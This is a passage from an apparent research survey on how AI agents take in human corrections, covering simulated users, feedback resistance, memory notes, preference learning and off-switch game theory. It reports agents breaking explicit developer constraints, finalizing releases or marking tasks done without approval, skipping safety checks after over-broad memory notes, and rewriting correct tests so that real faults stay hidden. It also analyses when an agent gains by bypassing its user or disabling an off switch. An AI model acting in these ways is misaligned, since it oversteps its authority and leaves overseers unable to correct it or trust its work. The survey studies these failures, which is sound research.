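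Kim and colleagues also tested whether the simulated users responded to what the agent did, since a simulator can word things differently from a real user and still give useful corrections. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real developer had objected to and another told to avoid them. A realistic user should have less to correct when the agent avoids those mistakes. They scored each replay by how much the agent achieved, with a penalty for needing more messages than the real session. The agent told to avoid the mistakes had a win rate of 66% with their own simulator and 51% with SWE-INTERACT's, which is no better than chance.

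One reason may be that SWE-INTERACT's simulated user often made demands the real developer hadn't made, asking for extra work in 70% of the replays. The test did use the simulator outside its original setting, with requirements that Kim and colleagues' own system had extracted from the recordings. In SWE-INTERACT itself, an agent succeeds if it passes the original benchmarks' checks, regardless of the simulated user's judgment of the work. But every extra request gives an agent another chance to break working code or forget an earlier requirement, so the drop to about 25% may overstate how badly agents do with real developers.

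A simulated user can also let an agent continue when a real user would step in. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from real sessions and found that stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer interventions. But when Kim and colleagues tested its simulator, they found that in 96% of replays it let the agent continue at least once where the real developer had stepped in. The paper's intervention counts may therefore be too low.

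Kim and colleagues also asked 16 developers to read replays of their own sessions. The developers marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said the simulated version kept insisting on something they would have let go. The simulator also reads every tool call and its result, which real users often don't, so it might give an agent corrections that a busy reviewer would never make.

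Kim and colleagues used their simulator to rank five models on 58 sessions. GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fourth on the 35 tasks in which the user's requests didn't depend on events during the work. The two models swapped places on the 23 tasks in which the requests did depend on such events, for instance a failed test. Each model tried each task only once, so the exact order is uncertain, but a model's performance on fixed instructions may be a poor guide to how well it adapts.

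### When clear feedback doesn't help

An agent can also fail after a correction because it can't use the feedback, even when the feedback is accurate and nothing needs undoing. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions that have definite answers, from competition mathematics to trivia. Whenever a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model could then try again, up to a total of ten attempts.

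The five models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several of Meta's Llama models, improved over the first two to four rounds and then more slowly. All of them stopped short of the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points short. Jiang and colleagues had another model sort the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. It classified 63% to 100% of them as failures to use accurate feedback, depending on the subject and the version of Claude.

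The researchers call this "feedback resistance", but the term covers two different problems. In one task, the models had to multiply numbers under unfamiliar rules, and none got more than 20% right. They may have been unable to do the arithmetic. Multiple-choice questions offer better evidence of resistance, because a model can find the answer by ruling out each option it has already tried. The models often went back to an option after being told it was wrong. Forcing them to avoid earlier answers raised their accuracy, but not as much as full use of the feedback would have.

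Jiang and colleagues couldn't find out why models resisted correction. Models weren't more resistant when they were more confident or when the subject was more familiar, and different models got stuck on different questions. Explanations did help more than only telling the model its answer was wrong, which is similar to a veto. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of the AIME problems with explanations, 27 percentage points more than without them, but this is a difference of only eight problems out of 30.

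In a later study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that models used most of the feedback they received. The researchers inserted mistakes into good answers and asked models to improve them. In one example, which is close to the shop's problem, a command that should delete only inactive users loses its condition, so it would delete every user. The models received either no feedback or one of three kinds, and a stronger model checked whether they had fixed the mistake.

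| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B, a small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Each step towards a fuller reply helped, but Gemini 3 Flash had little to gain because it found most of the mistakes by itself. On feedback from real conversations, where users had spotted the problems themselves, its success rate rose from 70% to 89%. That result is less certain because the automatic checks agreed only weakly with human checks on real conversations, though they agreed well on the inserted mistakes.

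Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report how many mistakes feedback fixes overall, and most of those mistakes needed only small changes to an otherwise good answer. Jiang and colleagues concentrate on the errors that remain after several rounds of feedback, often on problems where the model has to find the solution itself. The newer study also used a newer model, although neither tested how much that matters. A reviewer who tells the shop's agent that three orders are under dispute is supplying a missing fact, which is the easier case. If the agent has repeatedly failed to write a working archive script, an accurate explanation of the bug may not be enough.

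Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges can overlook the benefit of feedback. They took the cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only with feedback, and asked a stronger Gemini model to choose the better of its answers with and without feedback. The judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for inserted mistakes and 34% of the time for real conversations. A developer who used such a judge to test whether corrections help could wrongly conclude that they don't. Telling the judge what the user objected to should make this less likely.

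Some corrections may be unnecessary, because agents recover from many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

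Duan and colleagues suggest stepping in mainly when an agent is unlikely to recover. This makes sense while the shop's agent is only reading tables, where a mistake wastes little more than time, but waiting to step in is riskier when the next action is a deletion.

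## How far does an agent carry a correction beyond the case at hand?

An agent that has corrected its current action still has to decide where else the correction applies. Suppose the reviewer of the order deletion replies, "Leave out disputed orders." The reviewer might mean this query, any deletion from this database, or every record connected with a dispute, including emails and invoices. The corrected command is the same in all three cases, but the interpretation matters if someone asks the agent a month later to clear out old customer emails. Under the third interpretation, the agent should keep any emails connected with a dispute.

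The scope of a correction is the set of later situations the reviewer meant it to cover. An agent under-generalizes when it fails to apply the correction inside that scope, for example by deleting the emails in which a customer disputes a charge. It over-generalizes when it applies the correction outside that scope, for example by leaving disputed orders out of the annual sales report. Over-generalizing can be harder to catch, because writing a report wouldn't normally trigger an approval prompt.

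### Constraints that agents break

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, including some sessions from the SWE-chat collection, for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A language model extracted candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

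Agents violated an explicit constraint from the developer in 38% of the episodes, which made this the most common problem. The share was 49% for agents that run in a terminal and 32% for those built into a code editor. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Others marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required, even after repeated pushback.

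These figures are shares of recorded problems, so they don't show how often agents break the constraints they receive. Developers are more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small bug they can fix themselves, which probably inflates the share that are constraint violations. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems became rarer per user message, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them.

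An agent can also break a rule in the same task for which the developer stated it, so not every violation is a case of under-generalization. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4% of all episodes to the agent losing earlier context, and 36% to a failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Their labels for causes matched the experts' labels 72% of the time, and only the labels for severity of damage were less reliable. In the SWE-INTERACT benchmark, by contrast, forgotten requirements were one of the two most common causes of failure.

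Problems also recur from one session to the next. A session had at least one episode 52% of the time if the previous session in the same repository had one, and 34% of the time if it did not. Each kind of problem, including constraint violations, recurred in the next session more often than expected by chance. This would happen if agents forgot corrections between sessions, but also if some projects were harder or some developers complained more readily.

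The study reports that 91% of visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back. This is partly a result of how the study counts episodes, since it includes only those in which the developer corrected the agent or objected. If an agent noticed its own mistake first, the study would usually not count an episode. The 91% figure also covers only the 9% of episodes in which the logs show a resolution.

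In over 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had gone beyond what the developer had authorized, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation.

### Feedback that spreads too far

Making a model follow feedback more strongly may reduce under-generalization, but it can also make the model over-generalize. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off for feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They collected 100 pieces of feedback that should apply only in some contexts, writing half themselves and generating the rest with GPT-4.

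Their training method, C3PO, turns each sentence of feedback into three sets of examples:

- In-scope prompts are requests to which the feedback applies. The original model answers each one, then revises its answer to follow the feedback.
- Near-scope prompts resemble these but fall outside the scope. The model's original answers are the ones to keep.
- Out-of-scope prompts are ordinary unrelated requests, again with the original answers.

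For the rule "never delete records under dispute", an in-scope prompt might be a request to clear out emails, some of which are about a dispute. A near-scope prompt might be a question about how many orders are under dispute, and an out-of-scope prompt might be a request to translate a product description.

The training objective combines the three sets:

loss = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope)

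The first term makes the model prefer the revised answer, y⁺, to the original one, y⁻. It uses direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on comparisons:

L_DPO = −log σ( log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the revised answer relative to the original one. The other two terms each have the form −log π(y|x), where y is the original model's answer, so they stay low when the model keeps its old behaviour. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the training protects that behaviour.

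Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a small model. They scored how much the model improved at following the feedback where it applied, and how much its behaviour changed where it didn't. An ideal method would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

| Method | Following feedback in scope | Change out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
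| Same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Train on revised answers only | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Train on revised answers and unchanged ones | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Train on in-scope comparisons only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best in cases where the feedback applied, but it also changed many answers where the feedback didn't apply, even though the prompt told the model to be selective. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback was relevant halved the unwanted changes, but the model then also ignored feedback it should have followed. C3PO reduced adherence somewhat but reduced unwanted changes by much more.

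C3PO relies on GPT-4 to guess the scope of the feedback, because GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts. If the reviewer hasn't said whether "leave out disputed orders" covers emails, C3PO trains the model on GPT-4's guess. The experiments also concern the style and content of written answers. A current model may be much better at telling where feedback in its prompt applies.

### Permissions that outgrow the task

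More recent work has found over-generalization in what agents do as well as in what they write. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. An agent started a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

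The researchers then gave the agent a high-stakes simulated task, such as a large payment run, in a new session with the note loaded. In each task, the agent could find a problem by inspecting the situation or running an optional check. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 took it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The notes came only from coding chores, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

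An agent can carry a correction too far by writing a note that is broader than what the user said, or by applying a note beyond what it covers. One of Sonnet 4.6's notes began, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." An agent that followed this exactly would skip confirmation everywhere, although the user gave the instruction during a clean-up. Of 599 notes, 93% were rated broader than the instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale.

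That rating depends on how one interprets the user's words. "You don't need to keep asking me" could reasonably express a lasting preference about small chores, and it includes no limit. It is much harder to read as permission to skip a safety check on a payment, especially a check the agent could run without asking anybody.

To separate the two errors, Liang and colleagues gave agents the raw transcript of the first session instead of the note. The transcript contains the original context, so any error must come from how the agent applies it. With transcripts alone, the rate of unsafe actions rose to between 10% and 60% for the same two models. On tasks with a single action, the rate was 4 to 20 times as high with notes as with transcripts. On tasks where the agent processed a batch of already reviewed decisions, Sonnet 4.6's rate was about 83% with either. Keeping the reviewer's own words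 helps in some cases, but the agent can still misjudge how far they apply.

Reading an agent's notes may not reveal whether it will act unsafely, because how broad a note seemed didn't consistently predict how often the agent did so. Agents can apply procedures beyond the original case, just as they can with permissions. After agents had correctly updated outdated software tests, their notes led some to rewrite correct tests that had caught a real fault. Claude Sonnet 5 hid such faults in 82% of runs when it had its notes, 1% when it had transcripts and 3% when it had no memory.

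The experiments used mostly Claude models and scenarios designed to expose the problem, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues saw the opposite problem in real sessions, where some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to. Agents can apply the same request too little in the session where the user makes it and too broadly in a later one.

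### Where a correction can be kept

How far a correction reaches depends partly on where the harness or developer puts it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from feedback in words, distinguishes feedback that improves a single episode, feedback that persists through memory, and feedback that changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some harnesses keep feedback for less than an episode.

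| Place | How long the correction lasts | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | Until the agent makes its next proposal | The agent repeats the mistake later |
| The conversation | Until the session ends or the harness shortens the text | The correction is lost, or affects unrelated requests before then |
| A memory or rules file | Until someone changes it | A note without its original context applies too widely |
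| The model's weights | Until further training changes them | Unrelated behaviour changes, and nobody can simply delete the rule |

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, an automated check whose feedback lasts for a single model call. Beforehand, a language model turns a company's policy into code and yes-or-no questions. When an agent proposes a tool call that would change a record, the code checks facts in earlier tool results, and a smaller model estimates the answers to the questions. If the check flags a violation, the harness discards the proposal and asks the agent for another, adding an explanation of the problem to the input for that request only. Neither the rejected proposal nor the explanation stays in the conversation.

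The explanation can't mislead the agent in a later task, because the agent no longer has it. The agent can make the same mistake again, but the check can easily flag it again. A human reviewer who had to repeat "not the disputed orders" every month would like this arrangement much less.

The check is also weaker than a reviewer's veto, because it sends a changed record back at most twice and the agent's next proposal then runs unchecked. This limit keeps an overly strict check from blocking the agent indefinitely, but a bad deletion would run the third time the agent submitted it.

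In a single trial of 50 airline tasks, the check raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 50% to 72%. Sending every proposed change back once, without judging whether it was valid, left the rate at 50%, so the content of the feedback mattered for this agent. For gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back once helped as much as the check did. These comparisons vary the check itself, so they don't show whether keeping the feedback in the conversation would have helped or hurt the agents.

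An automated check can also apply only the rules someone has given it. Of 101 incorrect calls in the development data, 42 failed none of the check's questions, because those questions covered the company's policy but not the customer's request.

### Learning a preference from edits

An edit gives the agent a corrected example without a rule, so the agent has to infer the rule before it can store one. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose a framework for this, PRELUDE, and an algorithm that implements it, CIPHER. In each round, the agent receives a context, such as a document to summarize, and writes a response. The user edits the response, and the agent tries to minimize the total amount of editing over many rounds:

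total cost = Σ distance(response, edited response)

The distance is the smallest number of word fragments that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

CIPHER works in four steps:

1. It converts the new context into a list of numbers and finds the most similar past contexts.
2. It takes the preferences it inferred in those contexts and has a language model merge them into one description.
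3. The agent writes its response with that description in the prompt.
4. If the user changes more than a set amount, the language model writes a new description that explains the edit. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used. Either way, it stores the result with the context.

After the reviewer adds `AND disputed = false` to the deletion command, CIPHER might store "excludes disputed orders when deleting old records". The next time the agent deletes old orders, it would probably retrieve this preference. Whether it also retrieves the preference when deleting old emails depends on how similar the two tasks are according to the software that compares them.

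Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the source of the document. For example, this user wanted news articles rewritten as children's stories and encyclopedia pages as bullet points. The agent wasn't told each document's source. Each test ran for 200 rounds.

| What the agent learned | Editing cost, summaries | Editing cost, emails |
|---|---|---|
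| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all contexts, updated each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preferences by context (best CIPHER version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference, supplied each time | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The agent that used a single preference for all sources did worse on summaries than an agent that learned nothing, probably because it applied one source's style to the others. So storing a correction without its context can produce worse results than not storing it at all.

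CIPHER's outputs still needed much more editing than those of an agent that knew the true preferences. Three people who edited outputs to fit an assigned preference also changed about twice as much in CIPHER's outputs as in the informed agent's. The sample was small, and a simulated user who edits consistently to fit a fixed preference is easier to learn from than someone who makes careless changes.

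CIPHER also has no similarity threshold. It retrieves the closest past contexts even if none is close, and requires the agent to use the resulting preference. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) identifies the same weakness in personal agents, which have no way to reject retrieved memories that don't fit the task. In its tests, accurate memories from ordinary conversations distorted the arguments of tool calls in unrelated tasks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes using users' judgments to learn when and how a memory should influence a response.

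### A guarantee for learning from edits

There is no proof that CIPHER will keep improving. There is one for coactive learning, an older theory with stricter assumptions, introduced in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012). In coactive learning, the user only has to return something better than the system's proposal, not the best possible answer. For example, a reviewer who spares the disputed orders but overlooks a slightly wrong cut-off date still provides useful feedback.

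The theory assumes that the value of a response y in context x is a weighted sum of its features:

U(x, y) = w* · φ(x, y)

The features φ might include how much storage a command frees and whether it deletes disputed orders. The system doesn't know the user's true weights, w*. It starts with weights of zero and always proposes the response that scores highest under its current weights. After each edit, it adds the features of the edited response to its weights and subtracts those of the proposed one. This is the rule, here with a step size of one, that Bajcsy and colleagues later used for pushes on a robot arm.

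The measure of success is the average regret over T rounds, where y* is the best response available:

average regret = (1/T) Σ [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)]

The proof also needs an assumption about how helpful the edits are. Each edit must close at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best response, except for a shortfall ξ that allows for mistakes. (This α is unrelated to the robot's step size.) If no list of features is longer than R, the bound is:

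average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξ

The bound follows in three steps. First, the system proposes the response that scores highest under its current weights, so the edited response can't score higher under those weights. Each update can therefore increase the squared length of the weights by at most 4R², and after T updates their length is at most 2R√T. Second, the total value the edits added equals the dot product of w* and the final weights, so it can't exceed 2R‖w*‖√T. Third, apart from the mistakes, the edits closed at least a fraction α of the total gap, so the limit on added value also limits regret.

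If the user makes no mistakes, quadrupling the number of edits halves the bound. If the user's edits keep falling short of the assumption, the second term doesn't shrink, and the system may never reach the best response. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) later derived the same worst-case rate, a total regret that grows with √T, from a more general method for robots.

The guarantee covers average performance over the contexts that come up, so a system can meet it and still make a rare but serious mistake. How a correction generalizes depends entirely on the features. If one feature records whether a command deletes disputed orders, the edit to the shop's command affects only deletions. If the nearest feature records whether an output includes disputed orders, the system will also tend to leave them out of the sales report. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that the original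 theory assumes the learner has every relevant feature from the start, and it uses critiques from the user to help add the missing ones.

### Corrections trained into the model

What a model learns from corrections depends largely on how much of each reply the training keeps. Tayal and colleagues describe a range of methods. Some train the model on the full critique. Others use critiques to select good answers for training, or reduce them to a score for each step of an answer. The methods that keep the least reduce the judgment to a single number that indicates which of two answers was better. C3PO also trains on comparisons, but it generates many of them from one sentence of feedback, along with examples of where the sentence doesn't apply, so the set as a whole retains much of the meaning.

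A single number can hide differences that matter. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of two critiques, one of a correct but redundant answer and the other of a compact answer full of typos. Both might become a score of 0.8. Their alternative, a feedback-conditional policy, trains the model to produce an answer o from the request x and the feedback c that the answer received:

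π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

The two factors are how likely the original model was to give the answer and how likely that answer was to receive that feedback. The model can also learn from bad answers, because it learns them as answers that attract criticism. After training, a user puts the feedback they would like to give, such as "correct and clear", before the request.

With feedback from a language model, this method averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO, a standard method that trains on numerical scores, averaged 38.4%. Keeping the feedback in words made little difference to accuracy, but it let the researchers control the model's behaviour. On one benchmark, the model solved 68.5% of the problems when they asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when they asked for one that would earn harsh criticism.

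The experiment doesn't test whether the model can tell which cases a particular correction applies to. One result does suggest how feedback can accumulate. When the desired feedback included praise for conciseness, the answers kept getting shorter over repeated rounds of training, and the training became unstable. The researchers had to remove comments about length.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for words over scores in training a model to imitate people. The model tried again after a critique and was then trained on both attempts, so that it would no longer need the critique. It averaged 0.726 on ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for training on scores alone, and did better on eight of them. Critiques may help more in such tasks because no simple test can determine whether a simulated student or customer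 is realistic.

Ordinary replies can also serve as training data without anyone scoring them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model was to write each word fragment with how likely it would have been if it had already seen the user's next message:

score = log π(fragment | conversation, next message) − log π(fragment | conversation)

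Training then makes fragments with positive scores more likely and fragments with negative scores less likely. Suppose the shop's agent ended its deletion command without a condition on disputes, and the model gave that ending a probability of 0.6. If the model would have given the same ending a probability of 0.1 after the correction "leave out disputed orders", the score is the natural logarithm of 0.1/0.6, or about −1.8, and training makes the model less likely to write such a command again.

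The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations that a filter had selected for containing feedback. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and it didn't get worse on any of the main benchmarks. Training on unfiltered conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Messages unrelated to the previous answer produced scores close to zero, so the model learned very little from a change of subject.

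In a separate test with a simulated user, a smaller model adapted to that user's taste within about 50 interactions. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model's behaviour soon reversed too. A correction in the weights can therefore be unlearned, but that depends on further replies. If the shop's agent began leaving disputed orders out of sales reports, someone would have to notice and object before it could unlearn the habit.

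Unlike C3PO, the method doesn't include examples of where a correction shouldn't apply. Kleine Buening and colleagues checked for damage with general benchmarks, which would reveal a broad loss of ability but probably not that one kind of report was missing a category of orders. They also warn that the method can't distinguish a useful correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, a problem related to training that rewards approval. If many customers share the trained model, one reviewer's correction can affect the other customers too. Training a separate model for each customer would avoid this, but Gao and colleagues chose to store preferences as text partly because such training is expensive and could weaken the assurance provided by the original model's safety tests.

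## Does a richer reply make an agent more willing to defer?

A reviewer can correct a proposed action only if the agent stops for a reply. The harness forces a pause before some actions, but the agent can often choose to ask a question that no rule requires, or to avoid a pause by reaching the same result through a tool that doesn't trigger a prompt. Researchers have used game theory to work out when an agent that wants what its user wants should let the user decide. In their simplest model, a wider choice of replies makes deferring more attractive, but it may not do so if the reviewer makes mistakes or the agent knows something the reviewer doesn't.

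### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know how much its user would value it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the user either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the user, and switching off has a value of zero.

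Suppose the online shop's agent thinks there is a 60% chance that deleting the old orders is worth +10 to the reviewer. In the other 40% of cases some orders are under dispute, and the deletion is worth −10. On average, the agent's options are worth:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Stop: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth the most because a reviewer who knows about the disputes will block the deletion only when it would do harm. The incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of the best the agent can do alone, here 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative if the user always chooses correctly. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

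The result depends on the user's choice being connected to the value of the action. If lightning tripped the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about that value by waiting, and would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

The user in this game can only allow or stop the action. Now suppose the reviewer can also say "archive them instead", and that archiving is worth +4 when orders are under dispute:

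defer, with a redirection available: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

The incentive to defer rises from 4 to 5.6. An edit that deleted everything except the disputed orders might be worth +8 in the bad case, which would make deferring worth 9.2. In general, a reviewer who makes no mistakes picks the best available reply in each case:

value of deferring = E[max(value of reply 1, value of reply 2, …)]

Adding a reply to the list can't lower the maximum, so it can't lower the value of asking.

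It can lower the incentive to ask, however, if the agent could have taken the same option alone. Suppose the agent already knew how to archive the orders, and archiving was worth +4 whether or not any were under dispute. Its best option alone would then be worth 4, and the incentive to defer would be 7.6 − 4 = 3.6, less than in the original game. The agent also wouldn't need the redirection, because after a veto it would know that the deletion was bad and could archive the orders unprompted. A redirection is most useful when the reviewer knows of an option that the agent doesn't, or when a veto could reflect any of several objections.

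### When the reviewer makes mistakes

If the reviewer approves a bad deletion or refuses a good one with probability e, deferring with a yes-or-no prompt is worth 6 − 10e. This is better than acting alone only if e is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong about the deletion. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes this choice as one between the agent trusting its own belief and trusting the person to correct it.

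An inattentive reviewer removes most of the incentive. Suppose the reviewer refuses 13.6% of bad deletions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the planted command, and 3% of good ones. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 10 ≈ 2.36

The incentive has fallen from 4 to 0.36, so even a small cost of interrupting the reviewer would make acting alone the better choice.

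A redirection still helps if it doesn't make the reviewer more likely to make a mistake, but it may, because the choice is harder. With a 10% error rate, the yes-or-no prompt is worth 5. If a mistake still means approving a bad deletion or blocking a good one, the prompt with a redirection is worth 7.6 − 11.6e, where e is the error rate with that prompt. It is therefore worse than the yes-or-no prompt once e exceeds about 22%. Such a rise is possible, since participants in He and colleagues' study made correct plans worse by editing them.

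Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a user who errs more often when less is at stake, much as in Jeon and colleagues' formula. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is:

incentive = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the user's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the chance that the user overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if the user overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the agent is less certain and when the user's approvals track the action's value more closely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A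 Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any belief the agent might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but a designer can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with too little confidence gets less done for its user. In simulations, the loss from excess uncertainty was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

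In the game, the user is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture". In the shop this could be harmless, since an agent that can look up disputes in the database has less need to ask about them. It is more worrying if the agent's source is wrong. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people want.

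### Whether to follow every order

The off-switch game is about an agent's choice of whether to let the user decide. The harness can't enforce a constraint or redirection written as a sentence, so an agent that receives one also has to decide whether to follow it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that faces this second decision. In each round, the user orders an action, and the robot can carry it out or do something else. The robot estimates the user's preferences from the orders, then takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

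Milli and colleagues measure obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. They measure the benefit of independence as the average extra reward from the robot's choice:

autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot with a correct model never does worse, on average, than a robot that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if the user never makes a mistake. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. When the user made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more from not always obeying, but this took longer because the orders were less informative.

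Richer replies can also make an agent less willing to defer later. An agent usually learns more from an edit or a constraint than from a veto, so it becomes confident sooner and has less reason to ask. Suppose the shop's agent has learned enough to be 95% sure that its next deletion is good. Acting alone is now worth 9, and deferring is worth 9.7 even with the redirection available, so the incentive to defer has fallen from 5.6 to 0.7. This is a good outcome if the agent's confidence is justified.

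Confidence can also come from a poor model of the user. When the simulated robot's model left out features that mattered, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Suppose an agent considers only how much storage an action frees and how long it takes. Archiving the disputed orders frees less storage than deleting them and takes longer, so the agent will treat an instruction to archive them as a mistake unless it thinks the reviewer prefers slower actions.

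Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether it can find preferences that would make each order sensible. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow, but should err towards obedience while their models are unreliable. This advice concerns a robot that reasons about preferences. A language model may defer to a mistaken reviewer for different reasons, such as training that rewarded agreement.

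### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) again assumes a user who makes no mistakes, but gives the user and the agent different information. The two still want the same outcome, and they follow the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff.

In one example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

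| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code simply fails to delete the files on version 2.0.

If the agent always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, approving is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the user approves. The average payoff is:

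(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0:

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75

This is the best the agent and user can do without talking. The agent accepts a small loss on version 2.0 to get a larger gain on version 1.0 that the user would have refused. So an agent can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational user, even when both want the same thing.

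The difficulty disappears if either side can share what it knows. If the agent could tell the user which code it had, the user could answer correctly every time, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the user told the agent the version instead, the agent could get the same average without asking for approval. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, once one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions with no loss.

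### More communication, less asking

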